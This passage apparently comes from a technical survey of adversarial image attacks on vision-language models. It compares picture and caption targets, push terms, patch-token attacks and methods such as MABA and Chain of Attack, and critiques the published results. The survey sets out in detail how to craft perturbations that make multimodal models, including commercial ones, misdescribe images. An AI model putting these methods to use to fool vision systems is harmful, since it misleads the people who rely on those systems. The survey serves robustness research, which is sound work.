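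The picture target's lead is largest on BLIP, but this may be due to a misprint. The caption-target results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical to three decimals on all five text encoders, while their results for clean images and picture targets differ. One row is probably a copy of the other, since models with 224 million and 3.7 billion parameters are very unlikely to agree this closely by chance. The paper gives no way to tell which row is correct, so the clearest evidence for the picture target comes from MiniGPT-4 and UniDiffuser.

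The ranking is reversed on the surrogates themselves. On CLIP ViT-B/32, the picture target reached an image-caption similarity of 0.302, against 0.570 for the caption target. The generated pictures themselves were about as similar to the caption as the picture-target adversarial images were, as one would expect if the adversarial images' embeddings had landed near those of the target pictures. Choosing the loss with the higher image-caption similarity on the surrogate would therefore have meant choosing the caption target, which transfers worse.

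Despite the poor results on LLaVA and Img2Prompt, perturbations that steer these models do exist within a budget of 8, but the attack on the surrogate didn't find them. Zhao and colleagues took the images made with picture targets and refined them by querying each victim repeatedly, using its replies to estimate which pixel changes would bring the text closer to the target caption. With the budget still at 8, response similarity rose from 0.400 to 0.542 on LLaVA and from 0.476 to 0.791 on Img2Prompt.

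### When similarity and success disagree

Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and added a targeted success rate judged by GPT-4. ViECap and SmallCap are captioning models, and both LLaVA models are version 1.5. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the caption target and the second is for the picture target.

| Victim | Clean similarity | Response similarity | Targeted success |
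|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 0.442 | 0.770 / 0.754 | 69.3% / 76.6% |
| SmallCap | 0.481 | 0.558 / 0.658 | 22.1% / 47.1% |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 / 0.700 | 80.2% / 90.0% |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.446 | 0.447 / 0.449 | 3.0% / 2.6% |
| LLaVA-13B | 0.443 | 0.446 / 0.452 | 2.7% / 3.6% |

The picture target clearly works better on SmallCap. It also works better on UniDiffuser, but the similarities for that model, after rounding, match those of Zhao and colleagues on every text encoder. Xie and colleagues probably copied them from the earlier paper, so only the success rates are new evidence.

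On ViECap, the caption target has the higher response similarity, but the judge finds more successes with the picture target. Any unfair advantage the image-to-text loss gets from the scoring can't fully explain the caption target's lead in response similarity. The text encoder that supplies that loss's target is also one of the five that score the replies, but the caption target leads by about the same margin on each of the other four.

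An average similarity and a success rate can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose one attack makes the victim repeat the target caption almost word for word in 6 cases out of 10, with a similarity of 0.95, and fails in the other 4, with a similarity of 0.45. Its average is 0.75. Another attack produces a loose paraphrase in 8 cases, with a similarity of 0.82, and fails in 2, again with a similarity of 0.45. Its average is slightly lower, at 0.746, but a judge who accepts paraphrases gives it a success rate of 80%, compared with 60% for the first attack. On ViECap, the caption target may behave like the first attack, but Xie and colleagues don't report the distribution of individual similarities, which would settle the question.

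Text targets also seem to work unusually well on ViECap. Xie and colleagues propose an attack that blends caption and picture embeddings into one target. It worked best on ViECap with 90% of the weight on the text, but on SmallCap that weighting gave the worst results of the five they tried. A caption target may therefore lose less effectiveness on ViECap than on other models.

Xie and colleagues define the targeted success rate as the average score from a judge, which gives 1 point when the reply matches the target, 0.5 when it matches neither the target nor the original image, and 0 otherwise. The rate therefore includes partial credit for replies that miss the target. They also report the share of replies that no longer fit the original image, whether or not they match the target. If c is the share of replies that score 1 and h the share that score 0.5, the two figures are c + h/2 and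 c + h. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives c.

On ViECap, this is 58.7% for the caption target and 67.4% for the picture target, so the picture target still does better. On the LLaVA models, complete successes fall to between 0.3% and 0.5% for both targets. Nearly all of the roughly 3% in the table comes from half points for wrong answers unrelated to the target.

### The same comparison with the victim's own encoder

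Xie and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack. The LLaVA models are the largest they attacked, but these models also use a different encoder (CLIP ViT-L/14) from the surrogate (ViT-B/16). In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran both losses as baselines, with each victim's own pretrained image encoder as the surrogate. They call this setting black-box, although the attacker has full access to the encoder.

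With a budget of 8, the picture target then succeeded on 47.3% of images against a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and the caption target on 37.6%, counting only complete successes. Cao and colleagues also used a different optimiser and 200 rounds instead of 100, but these changes seem unlikely to explain a rise from less than 1%. The mismatch between encoders better explains the earlier failures than the size of the language model does. Size or some other difference may still matter, since the picture target succeeded on only 34.2% of images against LLaVA-NeXT, which pairs a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder with a 72-billion-parameter language model.

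The picture target did better on both measures for all five victims. Its lead in targeted success ranged from 5.5 percentage points on LLaVA-NeXT to 12.7 on MiniGPT-4, where its success rate reached 72.6%. If the image-to-text loss did worse only because it overfitted to the surrogate's encoder, its disadvantage should disappear when the victim uses the same encoder, but it didn't. The rest of the victim must therefore respond better to embeddings moved by the picture target. A plausible reason is that the projector and the language model learned from the embeddings of natural images, and the picture target keeps the adversarial image's embedding closer to those.

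### Uneven success with full access to the encoder

Even full access doesn't guarantee that a targeted attack will work. Zini and colleagues attacked the encoders of four recent open models directly, minimising the mean squared difference between the two pictures' embeddings. The table shows their success rates, averaged over four runs, with budgets on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Victim | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 |
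|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Phi-3.5-Vision's embeddings seem easy to move, but not to a chosen place. Zini and colleagues describe the model as highly robust to targeted attacks, yet an untargeted perturbation of the same size changed its description of the picture 93% of the time.

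The 2% success rate may not be due to the attack. Random pairs of photographs sometimes show the same kind of thing, and the judge would count these as successes without any perturbation. Roughly 120 of the 1,000 categories in the standard version of ImageNet are dog breeds, so both pictures would show a dog in about 1.4% of random pairs. Zini and colleagues don't report how often the judge accepted clean images, so it's hard to tell whether the attack raised the success rate at all.

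The spread between models could have several causes, and one may be which encoder layers the attack can reach. Zini and colleagues had to adapt the attack to each model because some implementations expose the encoder's intermediate layers and others only its final output. If the attack matches vectors other than those passed to the language model, it may disturb the passed vectors enough to ruin the description without bringing them close to the target. An untargeted attack would still succeed in that case. This explanation fits the results for Phi-3.5-Vision, but nobody has tested it.

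The optimisation may also have stopped too early. If the budget were what limited the attack, a larger one should raise the success rates, but they rise substantially only on Qwen2.5-VL and barely change on FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision. Zini and colleagues ran 50 iterations, and their printed algorithm takes steps proportional to the gradient. The size of these steps depends on the scale of each encoder's embeddings, so the same step-size setting may suit some models much better than others. Cao and colleagues used the sign of the gradient for 200 rounds and reached success rates of 34% to 73% with a smaller budget, although on different victim models and with a different judge.

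The choice of loss may also matter. Squared error counts differences in length as well as direction, so dimensions with large values can dominate it. The attack could then reduce the loss considerably while leaving many dimensions with smaller values close to where they started, and some of these may be important to the language model.

Reporting how close each adversarial embedding came to its target would narrow down these explanations. If the embeddings for Phi-3.5-Vision stayed far from their targets, the optimisation would be the problem. If they came close but the descriptions still didn't change to match, the attack was probably matching the wrong vectors. Zini and colleagues report only success rates, so the differences between the four models can't yet be read as differences in robustness.

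### Repainting one object

The advantage of picture targets described so far applies to attacks that replace the whole scene. Cao and colleagues also tested attacks meant to change the answer to just one question about a photograph, such as what colour a coat is. They had GPT-4o write a false answer as the target, and paired each question with another about an unrelated part of the picture. The final set had 1,065 cases in which every victim model had answered both questions correctly on the clean image.

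Here the caption target produced the false answer more often than the picture target on all five victims. The rates were 70.2% and 64.0% on BLIP-2, and the gap on the others was only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. Both losses also damaged answers that should have stayed the same. With the picture target, the victims answered the unrelated question correctly in only 66% to 81% of cases, and the caption target gave similar results.

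If an image generator receives little more than the false answer, such as "red", it has to fill in the rest of the target picture. The image-to-image loss then pulls the embedding toward the generated background as well as the colour. A better target would be the original photograph with only the relevant object changed.

Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Replace-then-Perturb*, build the target picture in two steps. To turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign, they first give the words "stop sign" to CLIPSeg, a model that finds the part of an image matching a text, and get a mask of the sign's pixels. They then delete those pixels and have an inpainting model, which fills gaps in pictures, paint a speed limit sign in their place. The target picture keeps the original street around the new sign. The perturbation covers the entire original photograph, as in other attacks, and people still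 see the stop sign.

Jang and colleagues match the patch tokens of the two pictures and ignore the class token. Most patches of the target show the same content as before, so the loss favors keeping their vectors roughly where they are. A caption such as "a speed limit sign" can't do this because it contains nothing about the street. In one example, the attack aims to replace the number 31 in a photograph with a safety helmet. With the caption target, the victim model's output also mentioned a person's head, presumably because helmets usually appear on heads. With the repainted target, its output was consistent with the actual scene.

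A larger test used 100 images with 1,001 questions. The answers to 499 of these should change when the object does, and the answers to the other 502 should stay the same. Five vision-language models provided reference answers to every question for both the original and the repainted picture. On a question whose answer should change, an attack scored a point if the victim's answer was at least as close to the reference for the repainted picture as to the one for the original. Ties counted as successes, so an answer that resembled neither reference could still earn a point.

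The attack was on LLaVA 1.5, with full access to its encoder. The table shows the share of points on the questions whose answers should change. The results for both targets use the same optimiser, word overlap as the measure of closeness, and a majority vote over the five sets of reference answers.

| Budget (out of 255) | Caption target | Repainted picture |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43.5% | 38.3% |
| 8 | 55.3% | 50.5% |
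| 16 | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| 32 | 63.3% | 66.9% |
| 64 | 62.3% | 68.3% |

The caption target scores higher at the usual budget of 8, and the repainted picture overtakes it only at 16. Jang and colleagues point out that the caption target is a single vector with far fewer dimensions than the full set of patch tokens. A small budget may be enough to move that one vector but not hundreds of patch vectors. A modified loss with a push term raised the repainted picture's score much further, to 76.8% at a budget of 16.

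The evidence that other answers stay consistent is weaker than the examples suggest. On the 502 questions whose answers should not change, Jang and colleagues found nearly identical similarity scores for all their methods, so they ranked three of the methods on each question. The repainted picture did slightly better than the caption target, with an average rank of 1.24 compared with 1.35, where 1 is best.

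The comparison also changes both the target and the features being attacked, since the caption target acts on the summary vector and the repainted picture acts on the patch tokens. Jang and colleagues did not test a fully generated picture with the same patch-token loss, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from keeping the original background.

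## Pushing an image away from the clean original

An attacker who only wants the victim to get a picture wrong doesn't need a target. The objective can be a push term on its own, which lowers the adversarial image's similarity to something that represents the original. An image push uses the clean image's own embedding:

minimise cos( f(x), f(x₀) ) subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

A caption push uses the embedding of a caption c₀ that correctly describes the clean image:

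minimise cos( f(x), g(c₀) ) subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

To push an image's embedding away from that of the clean original, an attacker needs only an image encoder and the original image. Pushing it away from the embedding of the image's caption also requires a text encoder and a correct caption, which the attacker has to write or take from a dataset.

The modality gap gives the two objectives very different starting values. An image's similarity to itself is exactly 1, and unrelated photographs have an average similarity of about 0.47 on the CLIP model that Liang and colleagues measured. Pushing an image's similarity to the original down to 0.47 therefore makes it about as unlike the original as an unrelated photograph would be. Its similarity to the caption starts at only about 0.3, and lowering that to about 0.1 already makes a correct caption score about the same as a random one.

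### The flat spot at the clean image

PGD can't start an image push from the clean image. Written as a squared distance to be raised, the objective is

D(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖²

and its gradient with respect to the pixels is 2Jᵀ( f(x) − f(x₀) ), where J is the encoder's Jacobian. At x = x₀ the bracket is zero, so every entry of the gradient is zero, however sensitive the encoder may be. The distance has its minimum there, and the ground is flat at the bottom of a bowl. Cosine similarity has the same problem, since it has its maximum at the clean image. PGD steps by the sign of each entry, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image would never change.

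A tiny random change to the clean image makes the gradient small but nonzero. Zini and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a scale of 10⁻⁶ to pixel values between 0 and 1, which is less than a thousandth of one 8-bit pixel step. If the noise is η, the embedding moves by about Jη and the gradient becomes about 2JᵀJη. A step of size α along the gradient then turns η into roughly (I + 2αJᵀJ)η, where I is the identity matrix. Each step most strongly stretches the pixel patterns that move the embedding furthest. This is power iteration, a method for finding the dominant direction of a matrix. The attack thus amplifies the part of the noise that lies along the encoder's most sensitive direction, at least while the perturbation is small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

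If the steps follow the gradient itself, as in the algorithm that Zini and colleagues print, the noise has to grow about 50,000-fold to fill a budget of 0.05, or roughly 24% in each of their 50 iterations. Steps that use only the gradient's sign are full size from the first iteration. Starting PGD from a random point within the budget, as many attacks do, also avoids the problem.

Pushing the image away from its caption has no such flat spot, because the caption's embedding differs from the clean image's, and some direction almost always moves the image further from the caption. A plain dot product between the clean and adversarial image embeddings, without rescaling them to length 1, also has a gradient at the clean image, since the attacker can lower it by shortening the adversarial embedding. But this may change the embedding's length more than its direction.

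### Leaving a region and reaching a point

With a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13 out of 255), Zini and colleagues' untargeted attack changed the descriptions of at least 93% of images on each of the four models they tested. At a budget of 0.20, the lowest rate among the models was 97.1%. The targeted version succeeded on between 2% and 41% of images at the smaller budget.

Pushing an embedding away from the original is easier than pulling it toward a target, partly for geometric reasons. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, and the budget lets an attacker shift the first by up to 10 units and the second by up to 1. If a shift of 3 units in any direction is enough to change the description, an untargeted attack can use the first dimension alone. If the target lies 3 units away along both dimensions, a targeted attack can get no closer than 2 units from it. An untargeted attack can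 concentrate on the directions where the encoder is weakest, but a targeted attack has to make progress in every direction that separates the original from the target. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, or hundreds of patch vectors with about a thousand dimensions each, so a targeted attack can fall short in many more directions.

The embedding also doesn't have to resemble that of any natural image. If it doesn't, the language model may produce a vague or garbled description, but the attack still succeeds as long as the judge finds that description different from the original one.

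The two success criteria would produce a large gap even without any difference in geometry. If a perturbation made the victim model describe some other ImageNet picture at random, nearly every description would differ from the original, so the untargeted rate would be close to 100%, while only a percent or two would happen to match the target. The actual rates for Phi-3.5-Vision, 93% untargeted and 2% targeted, are about what one would expect if the attack reliably destroyed the original content without replacing it with anything in particular.

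Zini and colleagues conclude that current vision encoders are inherently fragile. The untargeted rates support this, but the paper reports no control test with random noise of the same size. It is therefore unclear how often the judge would call two descriptions different under random noise alone.

### Moving the patch tokens

An attack can push the class token, the patch tokens or both away from their clean values. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) targets the patch tokens because models like LLaVA pass these to the language model and discard the class token. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial patch tokens, and uses no caption, question or language model.

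If the attacker pushes the class token instead, the patch tokens move only as a side effect. Mei and colleagues estimate this effect for a simplified encoder with a single self-attention layer, in which every token attends about equally to all the others. In this encoder, the patch tokens move at most about 3/√n times as far as the class token, where n is the number of patches. For 256 patches, that is about 19%. The 3 comes from assuming that one of the layer's matrices stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 1. Mei and colleagues measured a factor of 1.23 in LLaVA 1.5, which raises the 3 to almost 4 and the bound to about 25%. Real encoders have many layers and uneven attention, so neither figure is a reliable bound for them.

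The experiment is more convincing than the derivation. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 with a budget of 4 out of 255. CIDEr scores a caption by the phrases it shares with human-written captions of the same picture, giving more weight to distinctive phrases. The score can exceed 100. VQAv2 is a standard set of questions about photographs.

| Tokens pushed | Captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 accuracy |
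|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 115.5 | 74.5% |
| Class token | 25.5 | 50.0% |
| Class and patch tokens | 10.5 | 42.0% |
| Patch tokens | 7.1 | 38.4% |

Pushing the class token does considerable damage, but pushing the patch tokens does more. Adding the class token to the patch-token objective makes the attack slightly weaker, presumably because it diverts some of the budget to a vector that the victim model never uses.

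Mei and colleagues report a performance degradation of 94.5% in captioning and 75.7% in visual question answering. These are relative falls in average score across two LLaVA 1.5 models and OpenFlamingo, not attack success rates. Average CIDEr on COCO fell from 104.8 to 5.8. Average accuracy on TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in photographs, such as signs and labels, fell from an already low 33.3% to 8.1%. Both results are for a budget of 4. The attacked scores come from random samples of 500 images, while the clean scores come from the full datasets.

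On VQAv2, average accuracy fell much less, from 66.2% to 36.3%, a relative drop of 45.2%. VT-Attack, an earlier attack on visual tokens, lowered it to 26.5%, but ran for 1,000 iterations instead of 100. Mei and colleagues suggest that the drop is smaller than for captioning because models rely less on the image when answering questions. They measured average attention to image tokens of 0.08 for questions and 0.10 for captions, a modest difference. Guessing probably also keeps accuracy up, since many VQAv2 questions have a yes-or-no answer and a model that gets nothing useful from the image can still answer a good share of those correctly.

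The choice of distance had a large effect. The same attack on LLaVA reduced the CIDEr score to 7.1 with cosine similarity, but only to 39.6 with Euclidean distance. Mei and colleagues think that Euclidean distance concentrates the change in a few dimensions, some of which may barely affect the projector's output. They describe cosine similarity as the best choice throughout, but in their own results Kullback–Leibler divergence reduced VQAv2 accuracy further, to 33.2% compared with 38.4% for cosine. The result for Euclidean distance strengthens the suspicion that squared error weakened the attack of Zini and colleagues.

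If the projector is a single matrix that maps no nonzero vector to zero, it can't undo a shift in the patch tokens. Mei and colleagues show that the visual tokens then move at least σ times as far as the patch tokens, where σ is the matrix's smallest singular value, the smallest factor by which it stretches any vector. They report a value of about 0.6 for LLaVA 1.5. The change therefore always reaches the language model, but the bound can't be used to predict whether the answer will change.

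An attack through the whole model can still do more damage. The strongest one in the comparison reduced LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA to zero, while pushing the patch tokens away from the clean original left it at 10.1%. But the stronger attack needed the correct answers and a separate perturbation for each task, and would have taken an estimated 42 hours on the full COCO set, compared with 8.5 for the patch-token attack.

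When the victim has a different encoder from the surrogate, the attack's success depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. Images that Mei and colleagues computed on ordinary CLIP with a budget of 16 barely affected mPLUG-Owl2, lowering its CIDEr score from 132.3 to 124.9. Images computed on a CLIP encoder fine-tuned to resist perturbations lowered the score to 88.0. Mei and colleagues explain that such an encoder is insensitive to superficial noise, so the attack has to change features that other encoders also respond to. This explanation is consistent with the recognisable features that Croce and colleagues obtained from hardened CLIP models.

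### Away from every matching caption

Pushing an image away from its caption comes from research on image-text retrieval, in which a model finds the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Co-Attack, published in 2022, showed that changing the image and a word of the caption together works better than changing either alone. SGA followed in 2023 and used several captions per image and resized copies of each image to help attacks transfer between models. In attacks built on the retrieval model ALBEF and tested on the closely related TCL, SGA raised the success rate in caption retrieval from 15% to 46%.

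These figures come from Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability*, who introduced the Feature Guidance Attack as the next step. They replaced the plain caption push with a softmax over a whole set of texts. The attacker maximises

L(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log [ exp( f(x)·g(cᵢ) ) / Σⱼ exp( f(x)·g(tⱼ) ) ]

where c₁ to cₙ are the captions that match the clean image and the tⱼ are all the texts in the set. Apart from the temperature, this is the loss that CLIP's training lowers for each image, and here the attacker raises it.

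The plain caption push shares a weakness with the image-to-text loss. Its objective can improve when the image moves away from text in general, even if the same caption still ranks first. The softmax removes this weakness because a change that affects the image's similarity to every caption equally cancels out.

The gradient with respect to the image's embedding shows where the image goes instead:

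−(1/n) Σᵢ g(cᵢ) + Σₖ pₖ g(tₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability that the softmax currently gives to text k. The sum on the left pushes the image away from the matching captions. The sum on the right pulls it toward all the texts, most strongly toward those it already resembles. Once the matching captions have lost most of their probability, this amounts to a pull toward the nearest wrong caption. Zheng and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After the untargeted attack, CLIP usually assigned the image to the wrong class it had ranked highest for the clean version.

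With a budget of 2/255, the attack cut CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 62.3% to 0.004%, whereas an image push cut it to 15.3%. Unlike the image push, however, the attack used the same class descriptions that CLIP then chose from, so it optimised almost exactly what the test measured.

A retrieval test on the Flickr30k photographs shows more clearly how much this information helps. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 81.5% of the clean images and for 25.6% after an image push. The rate fell to zero when Zheng and colleagues built the softmax from the test's own captions. It fell to 11.5% when they used only short phrases made from the 1,000 ImageNet category names and treated the five phrases closest to each picture as its matching captions. The softmax therefore lowers the rate more than the image push does even without the test's captions, but the rate reached zero only with them.

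The advantage also depends on the task. In one task, ALBEF judges whether a sentence is true of a picture, choosing from three answers. The softmax version cut its accuracy from 79.9% to 5.7%, below the 33% expected from guessing, while the image push cut it to 42.7%. On visual question answering, where the softmax ran over 3,128 candidate answers, the two attacks left similar accuracies of 48.7% and 52.8%.

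The same loss can be used for a targeted attack. The attacker picks one text from the set and raises its probability, which moves the image toward that caption and away from the others. This could reduce the overshoot of the plain image-to-text loss, because crossing the modality gap no longer improves the loss. Zheng and colleagues demonstrate the targeted version only with visible patches pasted onto a few pictures, where heat maps show ALBEF's attention shifting to the patch. They give no success rates, and whether the targeted version transfers better than the plain loss remains untested.

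### Breaking the alignment in newer models

The retrieval attacks targeted models that compare or classify. *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) applies the caption push to models that write text. None of the models it attacks uses the surrogate's encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, so the results measure how well the attack transfers to models with other encoders. The method, called the Modality Alignment Breaking Attack (MABA), adds two components to the caption push.

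The first is a learned projection, a matrix that Li and colleagues train to map CLIP's image and caption embeddings from 768 dimensions to 676. They train it so that an image's projected embedding carries as much information as possible about its caption's. The attack then lowers the cosine similarity between the projected embeddings. Li and colleagues intend the matrix as a stand-in for the victim's own projector, which the attacker can't see. It may also work for a simpler reason, by narrowing the modality gap, though they don't test this. A constant offset between images and captions doesn't help identify which ones belong together, so the training objective does little to preserve the gap.

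The second component reduces the differences between patches. At several middle layers, the attack subtracts the average patch vector from every patch vector and computes the singular values of the result. These measure how much the patches vary along each main direction, and are all zero when every patch has the same vector. The attack shrinks the ten largest. Li and colleagues chose this objective after observing that other kinds of successful attacks also reduce the largest singular values in several encoders.

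They tested the attack on 1,000 COCO photographs with a budget of 16. GPT-4o scored each description by comparing it with human captions, and the scores here are out of 100. Up to 10 points are for fluency, so a completely wrong description can score above zero. FOA is a targeted attack from 2025, computed on three CLIP encoders at once.

| Victim | Clean image | Picture target | FOA | MABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
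| BLIP-2 | 77.3 | 73.6 | 72.0 | 56.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 63.7 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 16.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 82.0 | 68.5 | 57.5 | 43.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 73.9 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.5 | 62.3 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| MiniCPM-o | 79.6 | 61.3 | 43.8 | 29.9 |
| InternVL3 | 79.8 | 68.9 | 43.0 | 27.2 |

Li and colleagues report that the GPT-4o score for captioning fell by an average of 58.37% across the seven models, and VQAv2 question-answering accuracy by 31.63%. Both are relative falls, so 58.37% is not the share of descriptions that were wrong. The share that scored below 50 was 55.3%. Accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 68.7% on yes-or-no questions, but from 67.1% to 37.6% on questions whose answer was neither a number nor a yes or no. This supports the idea that guessing raises the scores on VQAv2.

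The comparison in the table gives MABA an unfair advantage. The other attacks try to bring the image close to a target, but the score measures only how much the description differs from the original. MABA also pushes the image away from the same reference captions that GPT-4o uses for scoring, and Li and colleagues trained the projection on the part of COCO that supplied the test images. An attacker with a new photograph would have neither of these last two advantages, but could easily write a caption for it.

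Their retrieval experiments compare MABA with other untargeted attacks. With a smaller CLIP encoder as the surrogate and ALBEF as the victim, caption retrieval on Flickr30k failed for 29.3% of images under SGA, 60.9% under the best later attack and 67.3% under MABA. MABA's 6.4-point lead over the best competing attack is much smaller than the gaps in the captioning table, and the projection was again fitted using the test pairs.

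On three commercial models, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the captioning scores fell from 81–85 to 39–44. Two LLaVA variants with adversarially trained encoders lost only 2 to 6 points, but their scores on clean images were about 13 points lower than LLaVA-OneVision's.

Li and colleagues also varied the size of the language model while keeping the encoder the same. Qwen2.5-VL had similar scores under attack with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, which is further evidence against the conclusion of Xie and colleagues that larger models are harder to attack. The two largest InternVL3 models resisted better than the smaller ones. Their encoder has 6 billion parameters instead of 300 million, but their language models are larger too. Attributing their resistance to the encoder therefore depends on the Qwen result, in which a larger language model did not help.

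## Combining the pull and the push in one objective

An attacker with a target can still use a push term. The perturbation then moves the image toward the target and away from the original at the same time. Let z be the embedding of the adversarial image, r that of the target and c that of the clean image, all rescaled to length 1. The combined objective is

maximise cos(z, r) − β cos(z, c) subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

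where β sets the weight of the push. With β = 0 the attack is a pull alone, and with β = 1 the two terms count equally.

For vectors of length 1, the objective equals

z·r − β z·c = z·(r − βc)

This is a single pull toward the vector r − βc. A push of this kind changes only the attack's target, which the attacker can compute once, before PGD starts.

Suppose the similarity between the target and the clean image, r·c, is 0.4, slightly below the average of 0.47 that Liang and colleagues measured between different photographs. With β = 0.5, the vector r − 0.5c has length √(1 − 0.4 + 0.25), or about 0.92. An attacker with no perturbation budget would align z with this vector. The similarity of z to the target would then be (1 − 0.2) / 0.92 = 0.87, and its similarity to the clean image would be (0.4 − 0.5) / 0.92 = −0.11. The table gives these two similarities for other weights.

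| β | Similarity to the target | Similarity to the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pull alone) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | −0.31 |
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.55 |

For an attacker who can put the embedding anywhere, the push does more harm than good. It reduces similarity to the target in order to remove a resemblance to the original that the target image also has. It also probably moves the embedding outside the region of natural images, where there is less reason to expect two encoders to agree. Liang and colleagues found no pair of CLIP image embeddings with a similarity below zero, but the pushed embedding has a similarity of −0.11 to a photograph's.

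### Whether the push is redundant

Pulling an image's embedding all the way to a distant target also moves it away from the original, so there is less need for a separate push. But an attack that stops short of the target can leave much more of the original in place.

Write s for the adversarial image's similarity to the target and p for r·c. The angle between z and c can't be smaller than the difference between the other two angles, which gives

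z·c ≤ ps + √(1 − p²) √(1 − s²)

When the image is at least as close to the target as the clean image was, this limit falls slowly as s rises. With p = 0.4, it is 0.87 at s = 0.8 and still 0.67 at s = 0.95. An image can therefore have a similarity of 0.8 to the target and a higher similarity to the original.

The limit is a worst case, but a plain pull tends toward it. An embedding reaches the limit when it lies on the shortest arc between c and r. If an encoder's embedding moved equally easily in every direction, the pull would carry it along that arc. A push would add nothing, because on the arc the direction away from c is also the direction toward r. In real encoders, the embedding moves much more easily in some directions than in others, so a push can add to the effect of the pull.

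To see what, split z into three parts: a component a along c, a component b along the part of the target that the original doesn't share, and a remainder at right angles to both. The objective becomes

(p − β) a + √(1 − p²) b

With β = 0, the objective is the pull alone and the first coefficient is p, which is positive. An embedding therefore scores higher if it keeps its component along the original. At β = p, keeping that component no longer raises the score, and when β is above p, keeping it lowers the score.

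Suppose p is 0.4 and the budget lets the attack raise b and the remainder to at most 0.5 each. A pull alone raises b and leaves the remainder at zero, so a is √0.75. The image's similarity is then 0.80 to the target and 0.87 to the original. Adding a push with β = 0.5 makes the attack raise the remainder to 0.5 too, which lowers a to √0.5 and the similarities to 0.74 and 0.71. The image is slightly further from the target than with the pull alone, but it is now closer to the target than to the original. With β below 0.4, adding the push would have changed nothing.

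For a transfer attack, the victim's value of s is the one that matters. An image's embedding may nearly reach its target on the surrogate but get only part of the way on another encoder. The attacker can't measure that value without access to the victim, so β is hard to choose in advance.

Xie and colleagues showed how a caption can mix the target and the original. They altered a photograph of a person holding a carp so that it would be mistaken for one of a man flying a kite, then added increasing amounts of random noise. UniDiffuser's caption changed from a man flying a kite in a park to a man holding a kite in the grass, and finally to a man holding a large fish in the grass.

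### Chain of Attack

Chain of Attack, proposed by Xie and colleagues, has the most elaborate of these objectives. It pulls the adversarial image toward a target picture and caption, pushes it away from the original picture and caption, and generates a new caption for the adversarial image at every step.

The attacker starts with two matched pairs. A text-to-image model supplies a picture for the target caption, and a captioning model supplies a caption for the clean image. CLIP ViT-B/16, the surrogate, embeds all four. The attack then fuses each pair into one vector,

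F = αv + (1 − α)t

where v is the picture's embedding, t is the caption's, and α is the weight on the picture. The adversarial image gets a fused embedding as well. At each of the 100 PGD steps, a separate captioning model called ClipCap describes the image as it currently stands, and the embedding of that description serves as t. In one run, the descriptions went from a bird in a park to two young boys playing baseball, and the target was a man and a boy playing baseball on a grass field.

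The attack maximises what Xie and colleagues call Targeted Contrastive Matching:

L = max( ‖cos(F_ref, F_adv) − β cos(F, F_adv)‖ + γ, 0 )

Here F_ref is the fused target, F is the fused original, and F_adv is the fused adversarial image. The margin γ is supposed to control how far apart the target and the original end up.

#### The new caption

ClipCap outputs a string of words. Xie and colleagues' pseudocode turns this string into a list of token numbers before the text encoder embeds it. Gradients can't pass back through these whole numbers to the pixels, so the caption's embedding is constant within each step.

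If the attack used the fused embeddings without rescaling them, the caption would have no effect. With w = F_ref − βF, the objective would be αv·w + (1 − α)t·w. Only the first term depends on the pixels, and its gradient points in the same direction whatever caption ClipCap generates.

The pseudocode does rescale F_adv to length 1, and this lets the caption back in. If u is the rescaled vector, the gradient with respect to the image's embedding is proportional to

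w − (u·w)u

The subtraction removes the part of w that lies along u, and u depends on the caption. Once ClipCap's description matches the target caption, u already contains much of that caption's embedding, so the next step puts more weight on whatever the description doesn't cover. The chain of captions can therefore redirect the image's gradient, but it doesn't add a gradient of its own. Running the attack with the caption frozen at its first value would show how much the redirection helps.

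#### The margin

The margin γ has no effect in the formula as printed. The double bars denote a norm, which is never negative, and γ is positive in all the reported tests, so the expression inside the maximum is always above zero. The cut-off at zero therefore never applies, and γ only adds a constant, which does not change the gradient.

The bars cause a worse problem when the difference inside them is negative. Increasing its size then makes it more negative, which moves the image away from the target and back toward the original. The difference would usually be negative at the start, when the adversarial image has a similarity of nearly 1 to the original. With β = 0.7, any target whose similarity to the adversarial image is below about 0.7 would send the attack in the wrong direction.

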